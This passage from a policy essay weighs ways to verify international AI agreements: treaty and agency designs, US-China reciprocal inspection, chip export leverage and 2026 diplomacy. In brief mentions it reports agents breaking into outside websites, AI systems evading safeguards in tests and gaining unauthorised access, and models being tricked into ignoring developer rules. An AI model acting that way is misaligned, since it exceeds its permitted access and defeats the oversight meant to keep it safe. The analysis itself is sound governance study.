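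Supporters can reply that a weak agency is worth having early. The annotations to MIRI's draft point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign its inspections to an agency that had existed for more than a decade. AI has no such body. An agency that only counted chips at sites governments volunteered would still train inspectors and settle definitions, and a later treaty could give it more powers. This is a good reason to found one, but it doesn't show that governments would ever grant those powers.

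The worst feature of nuclear inspections for an AI agency to copy would be the special treatment of the nuclear-weapon states, which choose which facilities to offer for inspection. If the United States and China could choose which data centres to show, the agency would be able to fully inspect every country except the two whose training runs matter most.

### Reciprocal inspection between the United States and China

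The two governments could check each other without an agency, as Washington and Moscow did. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) outlines a possible agreement of this kind. Each side would declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other monitor it. National laws would oblige companies and data centre operators to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A small secretariat that both governments control would compare the records with the chip inventories and ask for managed access if they didn't match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

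The agreement would give each side warning of the other's large training runs, but both could go on training larger models. It would require much less than MIRI's treaty and might still calm a race, since a government that can see its rival's runs has less reason to prepare for the worst. Daley warns that it suits both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If they do expect that, the leader would have little reason to give the warning, even though the side behind would welcome it.

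Politicians would also have to decide how much inspection is enough, a question engineers cannot settle. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

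Some of the technical work can begin before any agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, proposes that states install simple verification devices in their data centres and build one data centre, checked by both sides, that could test the other side's claims without revealing the data behind them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into checkable claims. It groups the possible checks into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and calls for research that both countries would trust. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers, who at least agreed on a description of the problem. They also say that the methods differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more testing and talks with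 the authorities.

Daley mentions an encouraging precedent, a group of scientific experts from many countries that spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later built the group's ideas into the treaty banning nuclear tests. He adds that two decades is too long for AI, and that those experts could rely on arms control institutions that already existed.

### Certified jurisdictions

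In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a fourth design, an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries instead of individual companies or models. A country would pass if its own regulators held AI developers to the international standards. The organisation would have no power to punish uncertified countries. Participating states would do that by refusing imports made using their AI and by withholding specialised inputs, such as AI chips, from them.

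The trade rule is a form of exclusion with two practical advantages. Foreign inspectors would mostly audit regulators, who have fewer secrets than an AI developer, and customs officers could apply the rule without entering the country. The rule is easier to apply to a whole country than to a product, because nobody at a port can tell which AI model helped to design a car.

The proposal leaves out military AI, so a government could move its most dangerous project into the defence ministry. It also depends on whether the United States and China take part. If both joined, few countries could afford to stay outside. If either refused, the others would have to stop buying much of what it sells. Antigua's failure to use its trade rights against the United States suggests that small states would not do this. A group as large as the European Union could bear the cost better, though not for long.

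Here is how the four designs compare on the five features of court authority.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Agency on the IAEA pattern | Reciprocal inspection | Certified jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction without case-by-case consent | Strong. Members accept constant monitoring in advance | Partial. Strong for most members, weak if leading states choose their sites | Partial. Each side accepts agreed visits in advance | Weak. A country can decline to seek certification |
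| Final rulings | Strong. The council decides by majority | Partial. A board makes findings, but others decide what follows | None. Each government judges the other | Partial. The organisation decides who passes |
| Officials who carry them out | Weak. Agency staff can monitor, but member states have to use the force | Weak. Inspectors report to a board | None. Each side can only respond in kind | Partial. Customs officers in other countries |
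| No lawful exit | Close. A state may leave, but without its chips | No. A state can leave by giving notice | No. The pact would probably allow withdrawal | No. Leaving is lawful but costs trade |
| Equal application to the strong | Equal votes in one version, but force is useless against nuclear powers | Poor if it copies the nuclear exemption | Good between the two parties | Poor. Large markets are the hardest to exclude |

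Of the four designs, MIRI's draft most resembles a court, and the United States and China have the least reason to accept it. Reciprocal inspection has almost none of a court's features, but it is the only design that nuclear rivals have already used on weapons they meant to keep.

### AI agents built to obey a treaty

Governments may soon use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, for much of their work. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI have explored an approach without inspectors, in which developers could build these agents to refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty. An agent that managed a data centre would then refuse to schedule a forbidden training run. An honest official might also refuse, but a government can bribe or dismiss an official.

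The main objection to treaty-following agents is that a government can also retrain or replace them. Other states would need proof that its ministries were using the treaty-following versions, which would again require inspection. Scher and colleagues note that people can still trick leading models into ignoring their developers' rules, so current training methods may not make agents follow a treaty reliably. Such agents could make it harder for a government to break a treaty by accident, or for one department to break it without telling the others, but a government that had decided to cheat would leave them switched off.

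### Chip supply as leverage

A few governments could refuse to sell AI chips to countries that don't admit inspectors, and most countries would have no other supplier. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and most of the fast memory comes from South Korea.

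The United States already uses this power for a different purpose. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department tightened controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip*. Exempt companies do not have to accept inspections of how they use the chips. The rule protects the American lead and does nothing for verification, but the same licences could include an inspection clause.

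The leverage over China is weaker than it looks because the United States has already used much of it. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while the country built its own supply. He put China "probably many years behind" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending the controls, so he had an interest in saying this. The small number of orders also fits the opposite conclusion, that Beijing would accept slower chips for some years to escape dependence on American ones.

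The United States could still offer China better chips in exchange for inspections. President Trump has suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. An inspection agreement could bring those sales forward. But every chip sold would strengthen the rival that American officials are trying to stay ahead of, and China would keep the chips if the agreement failed.

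China also has leverage. It had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that industry needs, but had suspended the ban until late November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Each country can hurt the other, which may help keep both to a bargain once they have made one, but neither can use supply to force the other into a bargain it doesn't want.

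Nobody has comparable leverage over the United States. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply American companies until Washington accepted inspectors, but they almost certainly won't, because all three rely on the United States for their defence.

### What governments have agreed to

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, urges UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". On 21 September 2026 the call had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The institution could become an inspection body, but the text gives it no power to enter a site or stop a training run.

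Neither the United States nor China signed the statement, nor did the other three permanent members of the Security Council. The Netherlands did, so one country with significant control over the chip supply supports the idea in principle. The statement remained open for other leaders to sign.

American and Chinese officials held one round of bilateral AI talks in Geneva in 2024, which achieved little. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. President Trump and President Xi Jinping revived the idea of talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

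At their Washington summit later that month, the presidents agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that they signed no formal agreement on AI. The channel could still prove useful. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside websites that year, including an Australian government portal. If such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing would need a way to find out whether it was under attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

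The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither this agreement nor inspections. It reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. The promise would be hard to check even if both sides meant it. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of AI in mobile weapons.

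The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Why they refuse oversight and why others want it

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly argued that international rules could hold his country back in its race with China. Bessent also argued on security grounds that Chinese models are already being used in AI-based attacks and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead.

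In the same week, Trump told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). These positions are compatible, because the United States can refuse any term it dislikes in a deal with Xi but could be outvoted in an agency with 15 votes. Trump has also said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term "super intelligence". A president who believes that will see even an accurate and impartial inspector as a threat to the American lead.

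Other American critics distrust China more than the institution. They argue that Beijing has a record of deceit in arms control and would use talks to complain about export controls. Supporters of the dialogue mostly defend it by limiting its scope. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want an exchange of technical practice that excludes export controls and negotiation. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports a more self-interested reason from former American officials, who think talks would teach Washington about China's advances and weaknesses. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it could also make Beijing wary of the talks.

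China speaks more warmly of international institutions. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, lists the role of the United Nations among the points on which the two governments disagree. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the technology with developing countries. They didn't propose that it inspect anyone, so China's support for it is weak evidence about whether China would let inspectors into its own data centres.

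Chinese commentators also object to letting Americans define what is safe. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong complains that assessments of American models rest mainly on standards that American institutions wrote for American companies. An inspection body would face the same complaint if it recruited most of its experts from American laboratories, where many qualified people work.

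The leaders who signed the September call cited AI systems that had evaded safeguards during tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and warnings that development could outpace governments' ability to manage the risks. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. Most of them govern countries that develop no leading models. These countries would share the danger of an accident in California or Hangzhou, and an international body is one of the few ways they could get a say in preventing it. Inspections would also burden them little, because most would take place in other countries.

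### Two states that already have the technology

The states that the IAEA inspects most closely have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Most of them had none when they made the promise, and in return they received help with nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours were not building weapons either. Some, such as West Germany and Japan, also had American protection. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would be limiting a technology they already have and want more of. They would supply any technical help rather than receive it, and neither relies on a stronger ally for its safety.

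An inspection body would also depend on the United States and China. When the IAEA verifies a reactor in a small country, it can draw on money, laboratories and intelligence from larger ones. If the United States refused an AI inspection, the body would have to make its case without American money and perhaps without American engineers. It could then send its finding to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

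Large powers have sometimes accepted equal treatment, as the United States and Russia did under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But by then neither relied on chemical weapons for its defence, and a rival that cheated would have gained little against a nuclear power. Both kept an exemption for their nuclear weapons. Trump and Bessent talk about AI as something the United States must not lose, which makes it much more like nuclear weapons than chemical weapons.

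If either government changed its mind, it would probably be because it had come to fear the technology more than it feared the other country. Both already say they worry about AI escaping human control, and a limit on that danger would protect each country from its own laboratories as well as its rival's. A government that believed this would have a reason to comply whether or not its rival could be caught cheating, though it would still want to see inside the rival's data centres before slowing work at its own.
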